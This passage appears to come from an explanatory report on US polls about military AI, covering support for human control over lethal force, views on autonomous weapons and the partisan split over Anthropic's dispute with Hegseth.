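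People were more united about human control. In the February poll, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Taken literally, that is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows some weapons to attack without human approval. Quinnipiac's question about selecting targets could also cover decision support, so many who answered "oppose" may object to work that Anthropic was already doing.

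None of these questions mentioned a missile 90 seconds away or an enemy with its own autonomous weapons, and such details can change people's answers. In an earlier Gallup survey, 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% supported it if other countries built them first.

Views of the dispute followed party lines. Change Research found that 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic, while 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth. Voters from military families preferred Anthropic by 44% to 35%. But in the February poll, 81% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force. In the Demand Progress poll, 52% of Republicans said the government should not be able to force AI companies to help it analyse Americans' personal data. Many Republicans seem to want limits much like Anthropic's, but don't want a company to impose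 them on the military.
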